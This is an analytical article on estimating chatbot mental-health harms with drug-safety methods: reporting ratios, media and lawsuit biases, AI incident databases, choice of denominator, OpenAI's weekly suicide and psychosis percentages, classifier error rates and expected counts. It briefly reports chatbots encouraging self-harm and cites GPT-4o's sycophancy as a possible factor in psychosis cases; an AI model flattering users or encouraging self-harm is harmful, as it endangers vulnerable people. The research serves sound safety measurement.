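Self-harm accounts for 20% of the reports about X and 10% of those about the other products. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 2.0. The reporting odds ratio is X's odds divided by the other products' odds, where the odds are the number of self-harm reports divided by the number of reports of other harms. The information component compares X's self-harm reports with the number expected if product and type of harm were unrelated. X has 40% of all reports, so it should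 have 40% of the 70 self-harm reports, or 28. It has 40, so the information component is the base-2 logarithm of 40 ÷ 28. A value of 0 means X has as many self-harm reports as expected, and 1 means it has twice as many.

| Measure | Formula | Usual threshold for a signal | Chatbot X | After 60 more self-harm reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 2.0 | 3.8 |
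| Reporting odds ratio | (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) | Lower 95% confidence limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | 2.25 | 5.6 |
| Information component | log₂ [a(a + b + c + d) ÷ ((a + b)(a + c))] | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The thresholds come from *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024), which notes that analysts vary the minimum number of reports. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) required more than 100 reports. It also gives the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio as exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)], which for X runs from 1.35 to 3.76. Chi-square, which measures how far the four counts depart from what chance would produce, is about 9. X therefore passes the first two tests, but the third is borderline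 because the lower limit of its information component is almost exactly 0.

Drug-safety researchers also call 40 ÷ 28 an observed-to-expected ratio, as *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) does. But the expected number here comes from other reports, not from the rate of self-harm in any population.

So a ratio of 2.0 doesn't mean that X doubles the risk. As with Claude's rated conversations, the share can rise because other complaints disappear. If X lost 100 of its 160 other complaints, the ratio would rise to 4.0. If X doubled every kind of harm equally, all the shares would stay the same and the method wouldn't detect the increase.

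### Publicity, lawsuits and the choice of reference set

Now suppose a newspaper runs a story about X and self-harm, and 60 people report cases they would not otherwise have reported. Self-harm then makes up 100 of X's 260 reports, and the proportional ratio rises to about 3.8 even though the amount of harm has not changed. This effect is called notoriety bias, and NHTSA also saw it in the complaints about Toyota.

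In New Zealand, after patients had switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, reports of side effects rose with media coverage. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage, about 26 after print stories and 79 during four months of television coverage. Some of those patients may really have felt worse, because expecting a side effect can cause it (the nocebo effect).

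Official warnings seem to matter less. *Stimulated reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) studied 100 drugs and found that reports increased after 21 real FDA alerts and 25 sham ones. But the public has learned about chatbot harms mainly through the news, so New Zealand is probably the closer parallel.

Lawsuits can distort a ratio much more. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9 for osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. Lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the 7,027 reports. When the researchers used only reports from health professionals, 148 remained and the ratio fell to 6.33, which is still a signal. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, so any register of chatbot harms would need to record who sent each report.

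The Weber effect is a supposed tendency for reports about a drug to rise until about the end of its second year on the market and then fall. Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds* explains that if the effect were general, nobody could fairly compare a new drug's reports with an old one's. But *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014) reports that a study of 62 drugs found little sign of it in FDA data, and *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy in the European Union. Someone comparing a month-old chatbot model with last year's should check for such a pattern, but has no good reason to assume it.

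Publicity about a competitor can hide a signal. If the newspaper story had been about one of X's competitors and had prompted 90 extra self-harm reports about that chatbot, self-harm would make up 120 of the 390 reports about other chatbots. X's ratio would drop from 2.0 to 0.65. Cutroneo and colleagues call this competition bias, or masking, and advise repeating the analysis without the suspected competitor.

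The choice of reference set, the reports that supply c and d, matters here as much as the choice of comparator did for rofecoxib. Early analyses suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, caused acute kidney injury. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that the signal disappeared once analysts used an active comparator (a different drug taken for a similar reason), and later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may even protect the kidneys. But a narrow reference set can hide a real harm. Several cancer drugs damage the heart, so a new one that does too may look unremarkable among them. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower sets as a check. For X, a comparison with other chatbots would miss any harm they all cause. Using complaints about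 phones or toasters instead would catch that harm, but would also flag almost any product that people talk to about their feelings.

### Statins and ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2007 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which keeps the World Health Organization's database of drug reports, warned of a possible link between ALS and statins, the widely used cholesterol drugs. Of 172 reports of damage to upper motor neurones, 43 concerned statins, according to *Statins, neuromuscular degenerative disease and an amyotrophic lateral sclerosis-like syndrome* (2007). The researchers examined 40 of these 43 reports. All but one described ALS, and in 34 a statin was the only suspected drug.

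They had been fairly careful. The excess persisted when they compared people of similar ages, and they found no excess for Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, which is evidence against a general tendency to blame statins for the illnesses of old age. They called for further study, but also told doctors to consider stopping statins in patients with the kind of disease reported in excess.

The FDA had found a similar signal in its own database, with 91 reports and scores (roughly, the number of reports divided by the number expected) between 1.6 and 8.5. It then asked the manufacturers for every ALS case in their placebo-controlled trials lasting at least six months. *An evaluation of a data mining signal for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2008) reports 9 cases on statins and 10 on placebo across 41 trials, with about 200,000 patient-years in each group.

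The rate ratio is 0.9, but with only nineteen cases, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 2.2. That rules out an eightfold risk but not a small one. *Lipid Metabolism and Statin Therapy in Neurodegenerative Diseases* cites a 2021 meta-analysis that found no link. *Mendelian Randomization Analysis Reveals Statins Potentially Increase Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Risk*, which used inherited differences between people in place of random assignment, estimated that statins raise the odds by 8.5%. Even if that estimate is right, the effect is far smaller than the reports suggested. Hammad and colleagues treat the signal as a false positive. Nobody has shown what produced it, but one plausible explanation is that doctors already knew statins could damage muscle, so they suspected and reported the drug when a patient taking it grew weak.

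Disproportionality analysis works better for harms that are rare and seldom occur without a drug. Cutroneo and colleagues cite torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. A trial may be too small to include a single case, while a national database might collect a dozen within a year or two. Heart attacks, cancers and suicidal thoughts are poor candidates because so many people have them anyway. The method might work better for a specific harm such as the belief that a chatbot is conscious and has chosen the user for a mission. Even then, it could show only that this belief makes up a larger share of one chatbot's reports than of another's.

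### Collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both compile news stories about harm from AI. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its size alone wouldn't prevent an analysis, since drug researchers have used databases with as few as 500 reports.

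A bigger problem is how events come to be reported. Doctors and patients report many rashes and headaches, and an unusual report stands out against these routine ones. Journalists have little reason to write about similarly minor problems with a chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that collections of this kind favour acute and legally visible events over slow ones such as growing dependence. Every incident in the study came through a third party, and none included a child's own account.

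Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with a more complete record, the reports California requires for every collision from companies testing driverless cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.123). Some of this is expected, because newspapers don't cover minor collisions, and the number of serious crashes needn't follow the total. But a reader of the database could not have told when collisions were becoming more or less common.

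Entries also vary widely in what they represent. One in the OECD monitor, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, is news coverage of the Danish study of 54,000 patients. According to an AI-generated explanation, it counts as an incident because the study "provides evidence of realized harm". An analyst counting entries would give the study's 38 possible cases the same weight as an entry about one death.

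For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, their software's estimate of the number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

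Drug databases contain duplicates too, but they do have a standard vocabulary of symptoms called MedDRA. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that analysis across many incidents needs a common taxonomy, and lists how to balance fixed categories with free description as an open question.

Products are also harder to compare when one of them dominates the reports. The press review *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles about only 36 cases, and 72% of the articles concerned ChatGPT. If a product has 72% of all reports, its observed-to-expected ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4, even if every self-harm report in the collection is about it. The proportional ratio has no such ceiling, but it would depend on the remaining 20 articles, about half of which concerned Character.AI, a service popular with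 teenagers.

Consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission look more like drug reports, because people send them in directly and they cover both trivial and serious matters. Gizmodo obtained a year of complaints about ChatGPT, which included subscriptions that were hard to cancel, bad advice about cleaning a washing machine, and mental health crises. An analyst could compare the share of mental health complaints across companies. But there were only 93 complaints about ChatGPT, and FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 against the major AI companies, so a few dozen people prompted by one news story could greatly change those shares.

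### Proposals for something better

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a reporting system for AI harms and cited the US systems for drugs and vaccines as precedents. California later passed a much narrower law. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it applies to only a few developers, covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and does not require the reports to be published. It would not cover a user's psychotic episode. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a public register open to clinicians, users and families, which would be closer to the drug reporting system.

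Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test for a register like that. It requires each group's share of users, but not the total number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under-18s are 10% of a chatbot's users but 20% of the people reporting harm, so they are over-represented by a factor of 2. If they report at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user for the same amount of harm, their true risk is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. The software repeats the test as each report arrives and corrects for checking many groups. On vaccine reports, it identified groups already known to have more side effects, using a fraction of the original data. However, the assumption about reporting has to come from outside the test, and the test shows which users fare worse than others, not whether the product harms them overall.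 Dai and colleagues deliberately exclude news-based catalogues.

Two proposals from 2026 try to use those catalogues by adapting methods from disease surveillance. Abraham and colleagues correct the counts for reporting delays, public attention (measured by Google searches) and the scale of use, then assign each type of harm to one of six phases, from no known cases to rare and under control. Using only the AI Incident Database, their statistical models agreed with the phases from California's collision reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% by chance. They concluded that an expert panel should decide the phase and use the models only as an aid.

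Mengesha and colleagues instead begin with a precise question in the form "Among these people or conversations, how many harms per year?" They then estimate harm and use separately, and decline to answer if the plausible range is too wide. In their main example, US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of conversations with a bad reply fell from 60% to about 33%. This is more useful than knowing that matches rose from 8 to 77. But the estimated improvement is based entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, which the researchers extended to every chatbot, and it measures bad replies rather than injuries.

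## Choosing the denominator

Incident reports don't include how much the AI was used. A company that has this figure can express it as accounts, people, time, conversations or messages, and its choice can change the harm rate by several orders of magnitude without changing the number of people harmed.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million registered accounts and 2 million users in an average week, and 200 of its users enter hospital with psychosis during a year. The average weekly user spends 90 minutes a week on it and sends 26 messages across 5 conversations. These figures are invented, though 26 messages is close to ChatGPT's real average.

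| Denominator (invented figures) | Total | The same 200 cases | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 10 million | 1 in 50,000 accounts | How many of those who ever signed up came to harm this year? |
| Weekly users | 2 million | 1 in 520,000 users each week | How many users will need help this week? |
| Person-years of use | 2 million | 10 per 100,000 | Do users come to harm more often than other people? |
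| Hours | 156 million | 1 per 780,000 hours | Does risk grow with time spent? |
| Conversations | 520 million | 1 per 2.6 million | How rare are the conversations a safety team must find? |
| Messages | 2.7 billion | 1 per 13.5 million | How accurate must an automatic filter be? |

Using registered accounts as the denominator usually understates the harm rate, because the count includes people who tried the product once and never returned. In the example, 8 million of the 10 million accounts are inactive in an average week. It can also overstate the rate if the cases include people who chatted without logging in.

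Either side of an argument can use a weekly figure, because it looks small as a percentage and large as a headcount. It also doesn't show how many users come and go. If 6 million different people used the chatbot during the year, 1 in 30,000 of them entered hospital, even though the rate per person-year of use is 1 in 10,000.

Person-years are the best choice for comparing chatbot users with other people, because public statistics on suicide and psychosis usually give cases per 100,000 people per year. But researchers must decide when a person counts as exposed. Somebody who opens a chatbot one week in four could contribute 13 weeks a year or all 52. If only active weeks count, the data will miss the case of a man who becomes too ill to type and reaches hospital a fortnight later. If every week after first use counts, years of not using the chatbot dilute the rate. Researchers can try both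 rules, provided that they apply each rule to both cases and time.

Hours work well for harms that happen only during use, much as miles do for car crashes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) measured time in its randomised trial because people exchange messages at different speeds by voice and by text. But a rate per hour can make a product look safer just because people use it for longer. If an update doubled the time users spent and raised the 200 hospital cases to 300, the hourly rate would fall by a quarter.

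Counting harms per conversation or per message has the same weakness, and the rate also depends on what else people use the product for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. If software use doubled and other use stayed the same, Claude's overall rate would fall even if the rate in personal conversations didn't change.

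The mix of conversations can also shift toward self-expression. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in all four countries. Signs of distress per conversation could easily rise during such a shift even if nobody's mental health had changed.

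### Duplicate accounts and heavy users

One person can have several accounts, and several people can share one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are in crisis, and half of all users also have a work account on which they discuss only work. The company sees signs of a crisis on 10 of 1,500 accounts, or 0.67%, although 1% of users are in crisis. If users in crisis instead reveal it on every account they have, the company counts those with two accounts twice.

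Samples of conversations contain repeats because one person can have several conversations. Anthropic drew 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 to study personal guidance, and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. Counting each of the original conversations as a different person would have overstated the number of users by more than half.

Usage data can leave out whole groups of users. OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use excluded business and education accounts, under-18s and people who had not logged in, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* reports that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts, how well the company spots teenagers who give a false age, or how often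 a safety alert fails. A harm rate based on alerts to parents would therefore have neither a reliable numerator nor a reliable denominator.

Heavy users distort averages even when every account belongs to one person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people whose chats had fed delusional thinking. They and their chatbots exchanged about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. At 26 messages a week, reaching that total would take about 15 years. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a few conversations must have been very long.

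Phang and colleagues found a similar concentration among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of the emotional cues measured, most users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations, so an average across all conversations describes hardly any of these users.

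Some heavy use is practical rather than emotional. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), programming made up 8.9% of conversations among the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 5.1% among the least active, while small talk made up 1.5% among the most active and 2.4% among the least. Counting by conversation gives extra weight to the heavy users who program, so the product looks less personal than it is for a typical user.

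A rate per message can be higher or lower than a rate per user, depending on who the heavy users are. Imagine 990 people who each send 20 messages a week and 10 who each send 2,000. If only those 10 show signs of psychosis, in 5% of their messages, the signs appear in 1% of users but 2.5% of messages. If the 10 had each sent only 20 messages, with signs in one message each, the signs would still appear in 1% of users but in only 0.05% of messages.

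### OpenAI's figures

The best-known percentages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October.

| Signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
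| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

News outlets converted the percentages into numbers of people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) multiplied them by OpenAI's total of 800 million weekly users to get about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and slightly under 600,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The multiplication is correct, but the totals include all users with these signs, whatever the cause.

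Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users, a share seven times as large. A paper that National Review quotes gives July 2025 totals of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users. On those totals, 490,000 people would have sent 1.8 million messages that showed these signs, or about 3.7 each. Somebody who sent the average 26 messages would have shown them in about one message out of seven. The other six, perhaps about recipes or homework, still count in the message denominator. A reader who sees only the 0.01% might think the problem trivial.

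The same calculation gives about 5 messages per person for emotional attachment. It doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's user figure includes only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI also notes that some people show more than one kind of risk, so adding the three user percentages would count those people more than once.

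Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026) still uses the 0.15%. Applying that share to 900 million people gives 1.35 million, but this estimate assumes the share stayed the same while the models and the users changed. OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

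Anthropic's figures count conversations instead of people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations. That is 0.33%, roughly twice OpenAI's 0.15%, but it also covers many more kinds of trouble than suicide, so the higher rate is no reason to think that Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

### Turning a week into a year

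The main US survey of mental health asks about the past year. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that runs it, reports that 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted it. OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure, so it can't be compared directly with these. Comparing it with the 1.8% could lead someone to conclude wrongly that ChatGPT users are twelve times less likely than other people to plan suicide, and multiplying 1.2 million people by 52 could lead someone to conclude wrongly that 62 million users plan it each year.

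Both would be making an assumption about how often the same people recur. If the same users show signs every week, the share over a year is still 0.15%. If each week is independent, so that everyone has a fresh 0.15% chance, the share who show signs at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 7.5%.

The headline figure of 62 million assumes that nobody shows signs in more than one week of the year, which makes the yearly share 7.8%. If people do show signs in more than one week, the yearly share is 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows them. An average of four weeks would give about 2%, close to the survey's figure for plans.

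These calculations also assume a fixed group of people who use ChatGPT every week. Users come and go, so more people use it in a year than in any one week, and the yearly share could even be below 0.15%. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs every week but 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT at some point in the year, the yearly share would be 0.10%.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* offers a little evidence on how often people return. It reports a survey of young people, 19.2% of whom had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, another 10.8% at least weekly and another 26.3% at least monthly. If the monthly group asked 12 times a year and the less frequent users asked three times, about a quarter of the advice-seekers would appear in a typical week. The yearly total would then be about four times the weekly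 one, so a weekly figure of 0.15% would become roughly 0.6%.

That is a guess, since most mental health advice has nothing to do with suicide and a suicidal crisis may pass in days. OpenAI could replace it with a real figure, because Phang and colleagues have already linked classifier results to the same ChatGPT accounts over three months. Until it does, the plausible range runs from about a twelfth to about four times the survey's rate for suicide plans, and it includes the 5.3% who had serious thoughts of suicide. So we can't tell from OpenAI's figure whether ChatGPT users are more or less suicidal than US adults.

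The survey's figures vary by age. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, 10.3% had serious thoughts of suicide and 5.1% made a plan. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* gives about 11% and 4% for the same measures among people aged 18 to 25. A chatbot popular with teenagers would need a much higher benchmark than the adult 1.8%.

Even a perfect yearly figure from OpenAI would measure something different from the survey. SAMHSA directly asks more than 60,000 people about serious thoughts of suicide, which *Any Mental Illness or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) defines as having seriously thought about trying to kill oneself. OpenAI can detect only what ChatGPT users choose to type, and some of it may concern a friend or a fictional character. If a third of users with a suicide plan told ChatGPT about it, a yearly disclosure rate of 1.8% would mean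 that 5.4% had a plan. People hold back in surveys too. When SAMHSA asked adolescents about self-harm without suicidal intent, 11.2% reported it, 2.9% were unsure and 5.6% did not want to answer.

### When the classifier is wrong

OpenAI's percentages come from automated detection, which misses some real cases and raises some false alarms. Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of real cases that a classifier detects. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. As with mistaken reports in the Astral Codex Ten survey, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare.

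If 1,000 of a million users (0.10%) are planning suicide, a classifier with 90% sensitivity detects 900 of them. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity.

| Specificity (invented) | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of all users flagged | Flags that are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 99.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 0.59% | 15% |

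At 99.9%, the company would report almost twice the true share, and fewer than half of the flagged users would be real cases. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in a footnote to its October post. It says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

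Anyone who knew a classifier's error rates could correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate),

where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. If OpenAI's 0.15% were an uncorrected share from a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be about 0.06%. With 50% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity it would be 0.28%. OpenAI's post gives neither rate and doesn't explain whether the company adjusted its estimate, so the 0.15% could be too high or too low.

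A public dataset gives a better idea of how large such errors can be. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. They found that 4.90% mentioned mental health at all, 23 times the 0.21% in which a real person was explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that creative writing and editing made up more than a fifth of conversations among WildChat's least active users, so a fair number of the troubled people in the collection may be fictional.

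McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against human reviewers on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. If the true specificity is 95%, the classifier would flag 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health, and the broad definition flagged 4.90%. The true specificity could be a few points higher or lower, since the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the broad estimate, 4.84% to 4.95%, accounts only for chance variation in sampling, so it is very misleading about the estimate's accuracy.

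In the validation sample, 67% of flags were correct, but that rate can't be assumed for another collection either. Together with the other two rates, it implies that about a tenth of the sample concerned mental health. In a collection where real cases are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false.

Severity scales raise a similar problem. In Anthropic's study, more than 95% of the Claude model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But if a human rated a conversation moderate and the model rated it severe, that would count as close agreement, even though the published rate of severe cases depends on the distinction between those two levels.

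Phang and colleagues point out that if one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, a longer conversation is more likely to be flagged by mistake. With a made-up error rate of 1 message in 1,000, a conversation of 14 messages has a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, and one of 500 messages has a 39% chance. The same problem arises when a company counts a user after a single flagged message. Heavy users could therefore appear to be in more trouble than light users only because they send more messages.

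False alarms can also hide a harm. Suppose one version of a chatbot leaves 0.05% of its users in crisis and another leaves 0.10%, a rate ratio of 2. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 0.145% and 0.190% of users, a ratio of only 1.3. To avoid this, a company can have clinicians check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and estimate the classifier's error rates for each version. The unflagged sample would need to be very large, because missed cases are rare.

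### The Vanderbilt figure

Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate, 28 cases or 0.013% of Vanderbilt's mental health patients, "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But a share of patients can't confirm a share of messages, even when the two figures are close. As the earlier calculation showed, the percentage of messages depends heavily on how many ordinary messages people send, and a patient's notes contain nothing comparable.

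In the comparison with 0.07%, both figures at least count people, but OpenAI's covers one week and the Vanderbilt notes cover about 176. If the same users showed signs every week, OpenAI's share over 176 weeks would still be 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt figure. If every week were independent, it would be about 12%, roughly 900 times the Vanderbilt figure. This calculation applies an estimate from October 2025 to years when ChatGPT had different models and far fewer users, but no reasonable version of it makes the two figures match.

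The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI looked for possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, including illnesses that began long before ChatGPT existed. Bergson and colleagues counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a note linking its worsening to a chatbot. Their denominator is psychiatric patients, who have far more psychosis than the general public, but many of them may never have used a chatbot. Some of these differences raise the percentage and others lower it, so even an exact match could have been a coincidence.

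Bergson and colleagues describe the 0.013% as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but their results section shows that they divided by all 215,712 patients in mental health care, whatever the diagnosis. If 5% of those patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the conditional share would be 28 out of about 10,800, or 0.26%, which is 20 times higher.

A rate per person-year would also need the time each patient spent in care. The 28 cases would be about 13 per 100,000 person-years if patients averaged one year in care, and about 4 if every patient had stayed for the whole period.

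Vanderbilt's figure is a reasonable count of what its clinicians wrote down, and OpenAI's may be a reasonable estimate of what its users typed in a week, but neither figure is evidence that the other is correct.

The Vanderbilt dates are also hard to interpret without a suitable denominator. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 cases entered the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with four in the previous 17 months. They mention that model's sycophancy as a possible reason but acknowledge that their design can't establish a cause. ChatGPT also grew from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to more than 900 million a year later, so cases could have more than doubled in that year with no change in the risk per user. To separate growth from risk, the hospital would need to know how many of its patients were using chatbots in each period. Clinicians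 could collect that number by routinely asking patients about AI use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend.

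## Calculating how many cases would have occurred anyway

If researchers know how many person-years people have spent using a product, they can use ordinary health statistics to predict how many users would have fallen ill or died without it. Epidemiologists call this prediction the expected count. It uses the general population as the comparison population, so it assumes that users would otherwise have had the same rates of illness and death as other people of their age, sex and country.

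### From reference rates to a ratio

The calculation starts from reference rates, which are the numbers of new cases per 100,000 person-years among men and women of each age group in each country. Researchers sort the users' person-years into the same groups, multiply each group's person-years by its reference rate, and add up the results. They then count the cases that actually occurred among users, under the same definition and over the same period, and divide:

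observed-to-expected ratio = cases among users ÷ sum of (reference rate × users' person-years in each group).

Unlike the ratio for chatbot X, this one uses the rate of illness in a population, so a ratio of 2 does mean that users had twice as many cases as expected for people of their age, sex and country.

Sorting people by age and sex, which epidemiologists call standardisation, can reverse a conclusion. Imagine a country where 25 in every 100,000 adults under 65 have a first psychotic episode each year, and two-fifths of those adults are under 35. A chatbot there has 200,000 person-years of use, most of it by young people, and 75 of its users have a first episode.

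| Invented figures | Reference rate per 100,000 | Users' person-years | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–34 | 50 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Women 18–34 | 30 | 60,000 | 18 |
| Men 35–64 | 15 | 20,000 | 3 |
| Women 35–64 | 15 | 20,000 | 3 |
| Total | | 200,000 | 74 |

Applying the national rate of 25 per 100,000 person-years to all 200,000 person-years gives 50 expected cases, and the 75 observed cases give a ratio of 1.5. Standardising by age and sex raises the expected number to 74 and lowers the ratio to 1.01. The users have more psychosis than the country as a whole almost entirely because they are younger and more often male.

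Chance also affects the count. When cases are rare and independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A rough 95% interval for a count of 75 is 75 ± 1.96 × √75, or 58 to 92. The exact method, which matters more when cases are few, gives 59 to 94. Dividing those limits by an expected count of 50 gives a ratio between 1.2 and 1.9, which looks like a clear excess. Dividing them by an expected count of 74 gives 0.8 to 1.3, which shows no sign of an excess but does not rule out an increase of a quarter.

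Standardisation can also reveal a harm. Suppose a second chatbot in the same country also has 200,000 person-years of use, but only 40,000 of them come from people under 35, split equally between men and women. The standardised expected count is 40. If 56 users fall ill, the national rate gives a ratio of 1.1 (interval 0.8 to 1.5), and most readers would see no problem. The standardised ratio is 1.4 (interval 1.1 to 1.8).

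These intervals cover only the chance variation in the users' own cases and treat the reference rates as exactly right. The reference rates are too high if they include people the AI has already harmed. If half of a country's adults use a chatbot that doubles their risk, the national rate rises by half, and the ratio of the users' rate to the national rate is 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, rather than 2. Rates from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 avoid this problem, though other things may have changed the rates since then.

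### Altman's 1,500 suicides a week

The best-known expected count for a chatbot comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though he did not call it that. In an interview with Tucker Carlson on 10 September 2025, he said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, so about 1,500 people a week are talking to it and still killing themselves (The Singju Post, 2025). He added, "assuming this is right".

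Altman's figure of 1,500 is the number of users who would die by suicide each week if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Nobody had counted the actual deaths among users, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths could not be calculated. Altman's arithmetic would give the same 1,500 whether the chatbot prevented suicides or encouraged them, so the figure is not an estimate of deaths caused by ChatGPT.

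Both inputs are roughly right. Fortune (2025) compared the 15,000 with the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, which is 13,800 a week and would lower the answer to 1,380. According to Nolan (2025), Altman had already suggested in April 2025 that one in ten people used OpenAI's systems. The 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed that autumn were close to a tenth of the world's population.

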